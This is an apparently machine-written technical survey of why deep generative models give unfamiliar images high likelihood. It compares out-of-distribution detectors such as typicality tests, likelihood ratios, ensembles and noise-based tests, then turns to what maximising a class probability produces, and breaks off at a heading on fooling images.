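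Serrà and colleagues measured a picture's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file. Across all the collections, the correlation between complexity and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on FashionMNIST. They concluded that file size alone would detect unfamiliar pictures about as well as likelihood does.

They then corrected the likelihood for complexity with the score

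S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher score marks a picture as more foreign. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 in compressed form, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its score is −0.2 and the photograph's is −1.0, so the house number looks more foreign. The score asks how much better the trained model predicts a picture than a general-purpose compressor does.

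The table shows how well the score worked for models trained on CIFAR-10, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a random foreign picture gets a more foreign score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the score almost always ranks the two pictures the wrong way round.

| Foreign collection | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
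|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA portraits | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction fixes the reversals, but it helps much less with collections that resemble CIFAR-10, and in one case it makes detection worse. With Glow, it also slightly tends to flag new CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.618 where 0.5 would be ideal.

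Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) traced the high likelihood that flows trained on photographs give to simple pictures they never saw to the local patterns that flows learn. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) summarises their argument: neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that a flow can predict them without capturing what the picture shows. Most of the likelihood then comes from how well each pixel matches its neighbours, so any smooth picture gets a high likelihood.

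Suppose, for example, that a photograph consists of independent pairs of neighbouring pixels. The brightness of each pixel follows a standard normal distribution, and the two pixels in a pair have a correlation of 0.95. A set of unfamiliar images has the same mean and variance for every pixel but a correlation of 0.999, so the two pixels in each pair are almost equally bright. A perfect model of the photographs assigns the unfamiliar pairs a log density that is on average 0.48 nats higher than that of pairs from the photographs.

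A CIFAR-sized picture contains 1,536 such pairs, so the average gap is 733 nats. The difference in log-likelihood between a random foreign picture and a random photograph has a standard deviation of only about 48 nats, so almost every foreign picture has a higher likelihood than almost every photograph. In this example, both kinds of picture have the same means and variances and the model has no errors, so neither a difference in those statistics nor model error can explain the gap.

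Convolutional networks are built to exploit patterns among neighbouring pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that in some settings flows detected unfamiliar pictures better when general-purpose layers replaced the convolutional ones. This suggests that the network's design adds to the effect.

### Entropy and intrinsic dimension

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the preference for simple data with the identity that links average log-likelihood to divergence and entropy. For test pictures from a distribution Q and a model with density p, it reads

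average of log p over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The divergence, KL(Q‖p), lowers the likelihood of foreign pictures. But if their entropy, H(Q), is lower than that of the training data, this raises their likelihood and can outweigh the divergence. In the pixel-pair example, the foreign collection's entropy is lower by 1.944 nats per pair and its divergence is 1.466 nats, which leaves it with an advantage of 0.48 nats per pair.

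House numbers average 2.389 bits per dimension under Glow when it is trained on CIFAR-10, and 2.057 when it is trained on house numbers. Their entropy cannot exceed the second figure, so their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per picture. The likelihood therefore includes a large penalty for unfamiliar pictures. House numbers still score higher than CIFAR-10 photographs because their entropy is much lower.

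The identity also explains why the score of Serrà and colleagues works. The compressor amounts to a second model, r, and the average log ratio of the two models is

average of log [p/r] over Q = KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p)

The entropy appears in both likelihoods and cancels. What remains is how much better one model fits than the other.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms separately, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They inferred that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN from how much more complex its pictures look. The identity holds for any two distributions for which its terms are finite, but it describes averages over a collection, so it does not explain why one particular picture gets a high density.

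Kamkari and colleagues (2024) used a measure that applies to single pictures, called local intrinsic dimension. It is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary while remaining plausible. A picture of a plain wall can get lighter or darker, while a picture of a lawn can vary in thousands of small details.

Adding a little noise of width σ shows how density depends on intrinsic dimension. On a flat surface, the noise spreads points on a line in one extra direction, so their density is proportional to 1/σ. It spreads points gathered at a single spot in two directions, so their density is proportional to 1/σ². Halving σ doubles the density near the line and quadruples it near the spot. In a space of D dimensions, the log density of data with intrinsic dimension d rises by D − d bits each time σ halves. Simple pictures have a small d, so their log density rises the most.

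A region with a low intrinsic dimension has little volume, so it can have a high density but contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues used this to build a detector that accepts a picture as familiar only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high enough. The detector rejects a blank picture because its intrinsic dimension is too low, even though its likelihood is high.

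Kim and colleagues report estimates that are consistent with this idea. One common method gives an intrinsic dimension of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for SVHN, though pictures in both have 3,072 values. Such estimates are rough, and a second method gives 26 and 19. Kamkari and colleagues' own measure, FLIPD, has also had mixed results. In the EDM2 experiment by Karczewski and colleagues, its correlation with PNG size reached only 29%, compared with 84% for negative log density. The idea may still be right even if FLIPD measures detail poorly in a model of that size.

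### A test on tabular data

Tables of measurements, such as medical or financial records, are a useful test because they have few columns and the columns are less correlated than neighbouring pixels. If high dimension and strong correlation cause the reversal, it should be rare in tables.

Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow called NICE on the normal rows of 47 tabular datasets and used its likelihood to detect anomalous rows. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detection methods also scored below 0.5 on that dataset, so the task is hard. The flow's average AUROC, 0.858, was the highest of all the methods.

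The team also reduced the number of dimensions in image data directly, by splitting pictures into nearly independent components and keeping between 30 and 1,024 of them. They then trained a flow on the result.

| Training data / foreign data | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
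| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

The reversal became weaker with fewer components but never disappeared. Detection also got worse in the direction where likelihood works well. So high dimensionality amplifies whatever difference already exists, but does not create the preference for simple pictures. The average gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while random variation grows more slowly.

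The pixel-pair example suggests that low dimension alone does not explain the result for tables. With just ten pairs, or 20 columns, the nearly flat foreign rows would still have a higher likelihood than the normal ones in roughly nine comparisons out of ten. The kind of anomaly must also matter. Anomalous rows in a table often have extreme or inconsistent values, such as those of a fraudulent payment, and such rows may be more varied than normal ones. If so, the entropy account predicts no reversal in any number of dimensions.

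Another of the team's results supports the role of local pixel patterns. They applied the same flow to ten collections of embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network computes to represent a picture or text. The AUROC was above 0.5 on all ten, though only barely for one set of film reviews. The embeddings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN had just 512 values, but their estimated intrinsic dimensions, 23 and 18, were higher than those of the raw pixels. Kim and colleagues note that Kirichenko and colleagues also found a weaker reversal with embeddings. An embedding keeps much of what a picture shows but drops most of the pixel-by-pixel detail, so the flow can no longer assign a high likelihood by predicting each pixel from the next.

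### Would a perfect model do the same?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the view that house numbers truly have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. They assume that even infinitely many draws from the true distribution would never produce a house number, which they consider reasonable but acknowledge is untestable. Under this assumption, the true density of a house number is zero, and any model that gives it a positive density is wrong.

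They make three objections to explaining the reversal by typicality:

- If the true distribution can produce foreign pictures, no method can separate the two kinds without error.
- In that case a wrong model can detect foreign pictures better than a perfect one.
- The typical set is an arbitrary place to draw the line.

The objection about errors is correct but weak, because the error rate can be far too small to matter. By the estimate above, house numbers make up about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the CIFAR-10 model's output. A detector could classify every house number as foreign and, in practice, never misclassify one that the model generated.

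To support the second objection, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and briefly trained another Glow model on 40,000 of its samples. The copy separated those samples from celebrity portraits with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the original. This odd result does not count against typicality in particular. Likelihood measures how common a picture is in one collection, but the best test for telling two collections apart must also account for the other.

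A stronger objection is that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set of long sequences leaves out the all-heads sequence. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable, so those two properties don't set the typical set apart. Its only distinctive property is that its members have similar probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should use that property.

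One explanation is that a tiny error in the model can make it rate unfamiliar pictures as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar pictures, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. If a model spreads just over 1% of its probability evenly across the unfamiliar pictures, it rates each of them as more likely than any familiar one. Its average log-likelihood on familiar pictures falls by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 unfamiliar pictures, about 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the average falls by about 0.0001 nats.

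With real images, the required error could be far smaller. If the CIFAR-10 model moved the 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of its probability that goes to house numbers back to photographs, its training score would improve by an amount too small for any computer to register. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training therefore provides practically no signal to correct the error. Zhang and colleagues found that PixelCNN++ could keep a high likelihood on familiar pictures when they explicitly trained it to give certain unfamiliar ones a low likelihood, so models of this kind can represent a better solution than the one ordinary training finds.

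This account holds only if the unfamiliar pictures occupy a much smaller volume than the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues think that is plausible, because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. The entropy account rests on the same premise. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, in turn, accept that model error is probably involved. If a perfect model gave house numbers a density of zero, their divergence would be infinite and their log-likelihood would be minus infinity, but real models give them ordinary finite values.

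Most of the accounts therefore fit together. Local correlations lead a model to favour smooth pictures. File size measures the simplicity it favours in a single file, entropy measures it across a collection, and intrinsic dimension measures it around a single picture. Low contrast is one form of simplicity, so the variance account covers a special case. Typicality explains why the favoured pictures never appear in samples, and model error explains why a picture that could never occur gets any density.

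The main disagreement is over whether a perfect model would show the reversal too, and the answer probably depends on the kind of picture. Zhang and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for house numbers, which a perfect model of animals and vehicles would reject. But people do take out-of-focus photographs, so the true distribution of photographs very likely includes some, and a perfect model would have to give them a positive density. There are far fewer distinct heavily blurred pictures than sharp ones, so each could have a higher density than any sharp photograph even if blurred pictures were extremely rare.

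## Can a generative model be made to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A model's likelihood alone doesn't reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but other statistics computed from the same model often do better. Each detects some kinds of anomaly and misses others, so users have to decide which kinds matter.

The simplest filter accepts every input whose likelihood is above a minimum, such as the level that 99% of the training examples exceed. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this filter rejects random noise but accepts images of house numbers and grey squares, which have higher likelihoods than most CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because a level high enough to reject most house numbers would also reject nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs.

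### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Their test takes a batch of M inputs from one source, where M can be 1:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training examples, to get an estimate Ĥ of the model's entropy.
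2. Draw 50 random batches of M examples, with replacement, from familiar data that the model did not train on. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
3. For each of these batches, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and Ĥ.
4. Set the threshold ε at the 99th percentile of the 50 distances.
5. Reject a new batch x₁, …, x_M if its own distance exceeds the threshold:

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ| > ε

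Strictly, step 1 measures how the model rates real data, which equals the model's entropy only if the model fits well. The researchers also tried averaging over the model's own samples, but that usually worked less well. With Glow trained on pictures of clothes, the sample-based version caught none of the batches of 25 pictures of letters, while the version based on training data caught them all.

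In an example with invented numbers, a model gives familiar photographs an average of 3.40 bits per dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.60, and the values follow a bell curve. The threshold for one picture is then 2.58 × 0.60, or 1.55. Averaging over 25 pictures divides the standard deviation by 5, so the threshold for a batch is 0.31.

| Input | Average bits per dimension | Distance from 3.40 | Threshold | Result |
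|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 4.10 | 0.70 | 1.55 | Accept |
| One house number | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.55 | Accept |
| One grey square | 0.60 | 2.80 | 1.55 | Reject |
| 25 photographs | 3.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 | Accept |
| 25 house numbers | 2.40 | 1.00 | 0.31 | Reject |
| 12 house numbers at 2.40 and 13 noisy pictures at 4.40 | 3.44 | 0.04 | 0.31 | Accept |

The house number passes alone because some individual photographs are just as far from the average, but a batch of 25 photographs almost never is. The last batch passes even though it contains no ordinary photographs, because the test uses only the batch's average.

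### Where the test worked and where it failed

The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test rejected when Nalisnick and colleagues used it with Glow. The test wrongly rejected at most 2% of familiar batches.

| Training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST clothes | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST clothes | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
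| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN house numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test failed wherever the foreign data had about the same likelihoods as the familiar data. PixelCNN, trained on the same images of clothes, gave letters and clothes almost identical likelihoods, and the test rejected only 1% of the batches of letters at every batch size. With a VAE, it rejected 99% of the batches of two letters, so success depends on the model as well as the data. When Glow was trained on celebrity portraits, the average for CIFAR-10 photographs was even closer to the entropy estimate than the average for new portraits, so no threshold could reject the photographs and keep the portraits.

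With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. The two datasets' similar average likelihoods are a simpler explanation than the one the researchers give, which is that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. The datasets have no classes in common, and the exception in the researchers' proof applies when the unfamiliar typical set lies inside the familiar one, whereas their explanation would put the familiar set inside the unfamiliar one.

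A test that uses more than the likelihood can help in such cases. One of the alternatives in the paper compares how each picture's log-likelihood would change if its pixels changed slightly. With PixelCNN, this test detected every batch of 10 letters. But it detected only 27% of the batches of 10 digits, while the typicality test detected every batch of digits.

### Different objects with the same likelihood

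The typicality test's threshold is set so that about 99% of familiar batches pass. But unfamiliar inputs can also pass, because very different inputs can have the same likelihood, as in the earlier example of 90 heads followed by 10 tails.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct an extreme case. A model turns each familiar picture into 3,072 independent draws from a standard bell curve. A random point on a circle of radius √2 gives a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. Repeating that pair 1,536 times gives 3,072 numbers whose squares add up to 3,072, the average for genuine draws. These numbers therefore have a typical density under the bell curve, even though all but two of them are copies.

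A typicality test applied to a single picture can rate even a familiar one as untypical. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) ran a one-picture version of the test on a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The pictures it rated most foreign were simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 is so varied that its photographs have both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the mixture. As Wang and colleagues point out, the theorems showing that likelihoods cluster around one value don't apply to image collections in general.

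### Comparing several models

Ren and colleagues (2019), whose method Nalisnick and colleagues describe, compare the model's likelihood with that of a background model b trained on perturbed data. The score is

log p(x) − log b(x)

and a low score marks an input as foreign. If both models predict a smooth background equally well, its contribution cancels, leaving the details that only the main model has learned. The file-size correction in the previous section works the same way, with a compressor as the background model. The method assumes that foreign inputs resemble familiar ones in whatever the background model captures and differ in the rest.

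In practice, the choice of background model matters a great deal. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) lists results for Ren and colleagues' ratio with Glow. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.064, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ratio almost always ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.851 on the same pair for a likelihood ratio with a different flow, but only 0.087 when digits were familiar and clothes foreign. The file-size correction can also fail. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.077 for it with portraits as familiar and house numbers as foreign.

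Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) used an ensemble instead. They trained several models on the same data and computed a score called WAIC, which is the average log-likelihood across the models minus its variance:

WAIC(x) = mean_k log p_k(x) − var_k log p_k(x)

One proposed method trains several models and relies on them agreeing on familiar inputs, where they had data, and disagreeing elsewhere. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the results reported for it. When they trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10, pictures of house numbers scored at least as high as the CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues also trained five models and got an AUROC of 0.332 for house numbers, where guessing would give 0.5. The variance between the models' scores was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Models with the same design, trained on the same data, probably make many of the same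 mistakes.

In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) use an ensemble differently, rejecting an input if it is atypical under any member. They drew data from a known distribution with 20 well-separated clusters in 100 dimensions, then trained five models that could have represented it exactly. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some components had to cover several clusters and the empty space between them. Nearly all genuine data were typical under each model, but only about 40% of each model's samples were typical under the true distribution. A test based on one model would therefore accept many inputs from the empty space.

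Requiring all five models to accept an input helps if they wrongly accept different unfamiliar inputs. But if each model wrongly rejects 1% of familiar inputs, the ensemble may reject up to 5%. Laine and Tomlin prove that a suitable ensemble can exist, but their experiment uses only synthetic data.

### Looking for patterns in the remaining noise

Wang and colleagues base their own test on the errors that an autoregressive model makes in predicting each pixel value. On a familiar picture, the errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. On a foreign picture, the model may miss some structure, which leaves correlations between neighbouring errors. The test measures the correlation ρ_l between errors l steps apart and computes

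Q = d × Σ_l ρ_l²

where d is the number of pixel values. A larger Q marks a picture as more foreign. For images, the sum includes only steps that link a pixel to others in the same column. The test would catch the repeated pair from the circle example, because every number equals the one two places earlier.

With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the test had an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting images of house numbers, compared with 0.16 for likelihood alone and 0.69 for a single-image typicality test. But with a similar model trained on TinyImageNet, its AUROC on the same task was 0.62, below the typicality test's 0.93.

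The researchers then replaced the neural network with a single multivariate bell curve, which captures only averages and correlations. Its likelihood had the same flaw, with an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but the white-noise test raised this to 0.95. The flaw is therefore not limited to neural networks, and a detector can do well on this standard comparison without recognising what the pictures show.

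Bomatter and colleagues use a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually converts between pictures and noise, and look for patterns in the noise. A familiar picture should turn into thousands of independent draws from a standard bell curve, so one picture provides enough numbers for two statistical tests. The first checks whether the numbers follow the bell curve. The second checks for repeating patterns, which would make some frequencies much stronger than others. The method compares both results with those for held-out familiar pictures and uses the more extreme one. Because the threshold is set on familiar pictures, a user can fix the false-alarm rate in advance, though a poor flow will miss more anomalies.

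With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the method's AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for portraits. On photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and compression, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the typicality test and 0.59 for likelihood. It did worst on reduced contrast, at 0.60, and fog, at 0.64. It also tended to flag familiar pictures with large plain backgrounds as unfamiliar, because the flow left traces of those backgrounds in the noise.

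A flow preserves probability, so inputs that the model almost never generates correspond to noise that almost never occurs. But that noise could still follow a bell curve and have no repeating pattern, in which case both tests would miss it. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about changing coordinates also applies, since another equally accurate flow could turn the same unfamiliar picture into ordinary-looking noise. The method therefore relies on how trained networks happen to treat unfamiliar pictures.

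Barkley and colleagues use two properties of a diffusion model's log density: how steep it is at a point, and how sharply it curves there. Their statistic is

T(x) = ‖∇log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p(x) along each coordinate. The numerator and denominator have the same average over draws from p. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, T(x) is the squared distance from the centre divided by d, so it is 0 at the centre and close to 1 for nearly every draw.

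The usual value of T for real pictures varies between models and collections, so the method measures T on familiar pictures at two noise levels and flags new pictures whose values are rare among the familiar ones. This takes two runs of the network and two derivative calculations that each need about as much computing as a run, whereas calculating the diffusion model's likelihood takes 1,000 runs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the method scored 0.814 for house numbers and 0.940 for portraits, but 0.477 for CIFAR-100, which is slightly worse than guessing.

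### Adding noise to unfamiliar pictures

Kim and Yoon try to correct the entropy difference that gives simple pictures a high likelihood. Their method adds noise to each input before computing its likelihood, with more noise for inputs that resemble the training pictures less. Noise raises entropy and lowers likelihood, so unfamiliar pictures lose their advantage. A separate network, trained on ImageNet, measures the resemblance λ as a number up to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ).

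With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But the resemblance score alone reached 0.995, and matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten dataset pairs. A variant that gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, with no picture, scored 0.994. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the ImageNet network.

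The researchers also tested the method with artificial resemblance scores that separated the collections only moderately well. With house numbers as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the full method scored about 0.82, compared with 0.76 for resemblance alone. But the flow's ordinary likelihood already scored 0.997 on this pair, so the experiment does not show that the flow helps where likelihood fails.

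### Using every part of a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution out of simpler ones by multiplying and averaging them. Each node is a distribution over some of the variables, and many quantities that are intractable for neural networks can be computed exactly. Ventola, Braun and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* that ordinary circuits are still not robust to unfamiliar data.

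Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the likelihood at many nodes of a probabilistic circuit instead of only the final one. They average these values over a batch and compare them with the averages that the circuit predicts. On five collections of tabular data, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, their test detected 72% of unfamiliar batches of 10 and 99% of unfamiliar batches of 100, compared with 35% and 61% for the typicality test. It detected only 4% of single unfamiliar inputs, which is no better than chance. They report these detection rates instead of AUROC.

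Large batches also expose the model's own errors. With 1,000 rows per batch, the new test rejected 18% of genuine familiar batches. On full-size pictures of digits, which are harder to model, it rejected 82%. The typicality test wrongly rejected 75% on the tables, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because its threshold was set with samples from the circuit. The original procedure uses held-out real data, which allows for some of the model's errors.

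*Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues) uses circuits to test whether an input belongs to a distribution. The test computes exact p-values for several variables at once. A p-value is the probability that a familiar input would look at least as extreme as the one being tested.

### How the methods compare

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection. The first three rows are results for Glow that Barkley and colleagues reproduce from earlier work.

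| Method | What it assumes about anomalies | House numbers | Portraits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test, one picture | Their likelihood is unusually high or low | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 |
| Ratio to a background model | They differ from familiar inputs in more than background | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| WAIC ensemble | Models disagree about them | 0.143 | 0.928 | 0.532 |
| White-noise test, PixelCNN++ | They leave correlated prediction errors | 0.83 | 0.97 | – |
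| Steepness and curvature | The ratio of the two is unusual | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 |
| Tests on a flow's noise | Their noise has the wrong shape or a pattern | 0.946 | 0.671 | – |
| Noise scaled by resemblance | They look unfamiliar to an ImageNet network | 0.992 | 0.983 | – |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the papers used different models and prepared the pictures differently. The portraits were originally larger than the CIFAR-10 photographs, and enlarging the photographs to match makes them blurry and therefore easy to tell from the portraits. According to Bomatter and colleagues, one diffusion-based detector scored 0.999 on this pair with enlarged photographs and 0.502 with shrunken portraits. In their own experiments, which used shrunken portraits, the one-picture typicality test scored 0.421, about half the figure in the table.

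CIFAR-100 is hard for most of these methods because its images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10 in size, texture and style, and differ mainly in what they show.

### Why no detector works against every alternative

Zhang and colleagues prove that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about where the unfamiliar inputs come from. For example, suppose a bank's detector flags 1% of ordinary card payments. A thief who makes only the kinds of payment that the detector accepts will never trigger it, so the bank would do better against this thief by flagging 1% of payments at random. Changing the detector doesn't solve the problem, because a thief could imitate the payments that the new one accepts.

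The same argument applies to AUROC. For any detector, suppose the foreign inputs are distributed like the half of the familiar inputs that it scores as least suspicious. Half the time, a random familiar input comes from the other half and so scores higher than a random foreign input. The rest of the time, each input is equally likely to score higher. The foreign input therefore scores higher a quarter of the time, which makes the AUROC 0.25.

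Testing inputs in batches makes detection easier but still requires assumptions. Laine and Tomlin cite theorems that guarantee some chance of detecting any source that differs from the familiar distribution by at least a set amount. That minimum difference is an assumption, and the tests also require exact knowledge of the familiar distribution.

If the foreign distribution q is known, then by a standard theorem in statistics, the best test for one input at any false-alarm rate flags the inputs with the highest values of q(x)/p(x). If q is spread evenly over all possible pictures, these are the inputs with the lowest likelihood, so the likelihood filter is the best test for random noise. For blurred pictures, the best test would flag many inputs with a high likelihood.

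Testing both ends of the bell curve instead of one raises the threshold only slightly. In the invented example, with a 1% false-alarm rate, it rises from 2.33 standard deviations to 2.58. But pictures can be unusual in a vast number of other ways, and each further check either adds false alarms or requires making the others more lenient.

A detector can also be trained on examples of anomalies, but it may then miss other kinds. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that detectors trained on distorted copies of familiar pictures fail on some collections of unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on classifiers trained only on familiar data measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, a classifier may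 give "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities even when the picture is of a familiar kind.

Before choosing a detector, a user therefore has to specify:

- **Which differences matter.** A hospital may want to accept scans from a new machine but flag scans of a different organ, even if the new machine changes the pixels more.
- **Where anomalies are likely to come from.** A faulty sensor, a new kind of object and a deliberate forgery call for different tests.
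- **Whether inputs come singly or in batches.** A batch test can reveal that a camera has gone out of focus, but it can miss one bad picture among many good ones.
- **How many false alarms are acceptable, and what to do when the evidence is unclear.** The typicality test accepts a batch unless there is strong evidence against it, so it accepts most foreign inputs when the evidence is weak. Nalisnick and colleagues say that safety-critical uses should start from the opposite assumption, treating inputs as foreign until there is evidence that they are familiar. They suggest building such a test with additional collections of data.

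## What does a system produce when it maximises the probability of a category?

A system that maximises the probability of a category often produces an output that looks nothing like a member of that category. In 2014, researchers produced pictures resembling television static that a leading classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. In 2026, a similar search produced nearly blank pictures that a common type of image model rated as better matches for a label than real photographs. A small mathematical example shows that this can happen even when the classifier makes no errors.

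### One example under three rules

Suppose objects are lists of d numbers and come from two equally common classes. In both classes, the numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The first number, x₁, averages +1 in class c and −1 in the other class, and all the other numbers average 0. Only x₁ carries information about the class, and Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁))

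Let d be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 picture. The three selection rules then give very different results:

- **Sampling from p(x|c)** usually gives an x₁ between −1 and 3. The other 3,071 numbers look like random noise and put the object in the thin shell described earlier, about 55 from the centre. In 16% of samples x₁ is negative, so the classifier favours the wrong class.
- **The mode of p(x|c)** has an x₁ of 1 and zeros everywhere else. The classifier gives it a probability of 88%.
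- **Maximising p(c|x)** sends x₁ towards infinity, because every increase raises the probability. The other numbers can take any values, because they have no effect.

At x₁ = 10, the classifier gives class c a probability of about 99.9999998%. But the density of x₁ within the class is about 10⁻¹⁸ there, compared with 0.4 at the class mean, and about one member in 10¹⁹ has a value that high. A lower target probability gives a much more typical value. The probability reaches 99% at x₁ = 2.3, and about a tenth of the members lie beyond that point.

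Gradient ascent repeatedly changes an object in the direction that raises the score fastest. Here that means changing only x₁, because the other numbers don't affect the probability, so they keep their starting values. Whether the search starts from noise or from a list of zeros, it returns its starting point with one number made large, and the classifier gives both results the same score.

This classifier is exact, but its probabilities assume that every object comes from one of the two classes. When an input is far from both, the classifier only compares two very poor explanations. If every number in the input is random noise with a standard deviation of 10, it assigns at least 99% probability to one of the classes for 82% of inputs, compared with only 10% of genuine objects.

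### How the negative examples change the answer

Now replace the other class with a broad background, in which every number averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 10. The log odds of class c become

log [p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x))] = d log 10 − ½‖x − μ‖² + ‖x‖²/200

where μ is the class mean. The middle term penalises distance from the class and outweighs the last term far away, so the odds now have a peak. Setting the slope to zero gives x₁ = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and zeros everywhere else. This is almost exactly the mode of p(x|c). It is a much better answer, but still an untypical one, since no real member has 3,071 numbers so close to zero.

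The new classifier also assigns a probability of almost 1 to many objects that are not members. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 lies about twice as far from the centre as members do, and class c almost never produces it. But the background produces it even more rarely, so the classifier's probability for class c differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁴³⁰. A computer would normally round both this probability and the one at the true maximum to 1, so a search that stops when the reported probability reaches 1 could stop at either.

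Using both kinds of negative example does not solve the problem in high dimensions:

| Negative examples | First number at the maximum | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite class | Infinite | Anything |
| The broad background | 1.01 | 0 |
| Both, each as common as class c | About 118 | 0 |

The opposite class pushes x₁ upwards until the background becomes a plausible alternative to class c. In 3,072 dimensions this happens very far out, because the background spreads its probability over an enormous volume. In two dimensions, the maximum with both kinds of negative is at about x₁ = 2.2.

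### Fooling images

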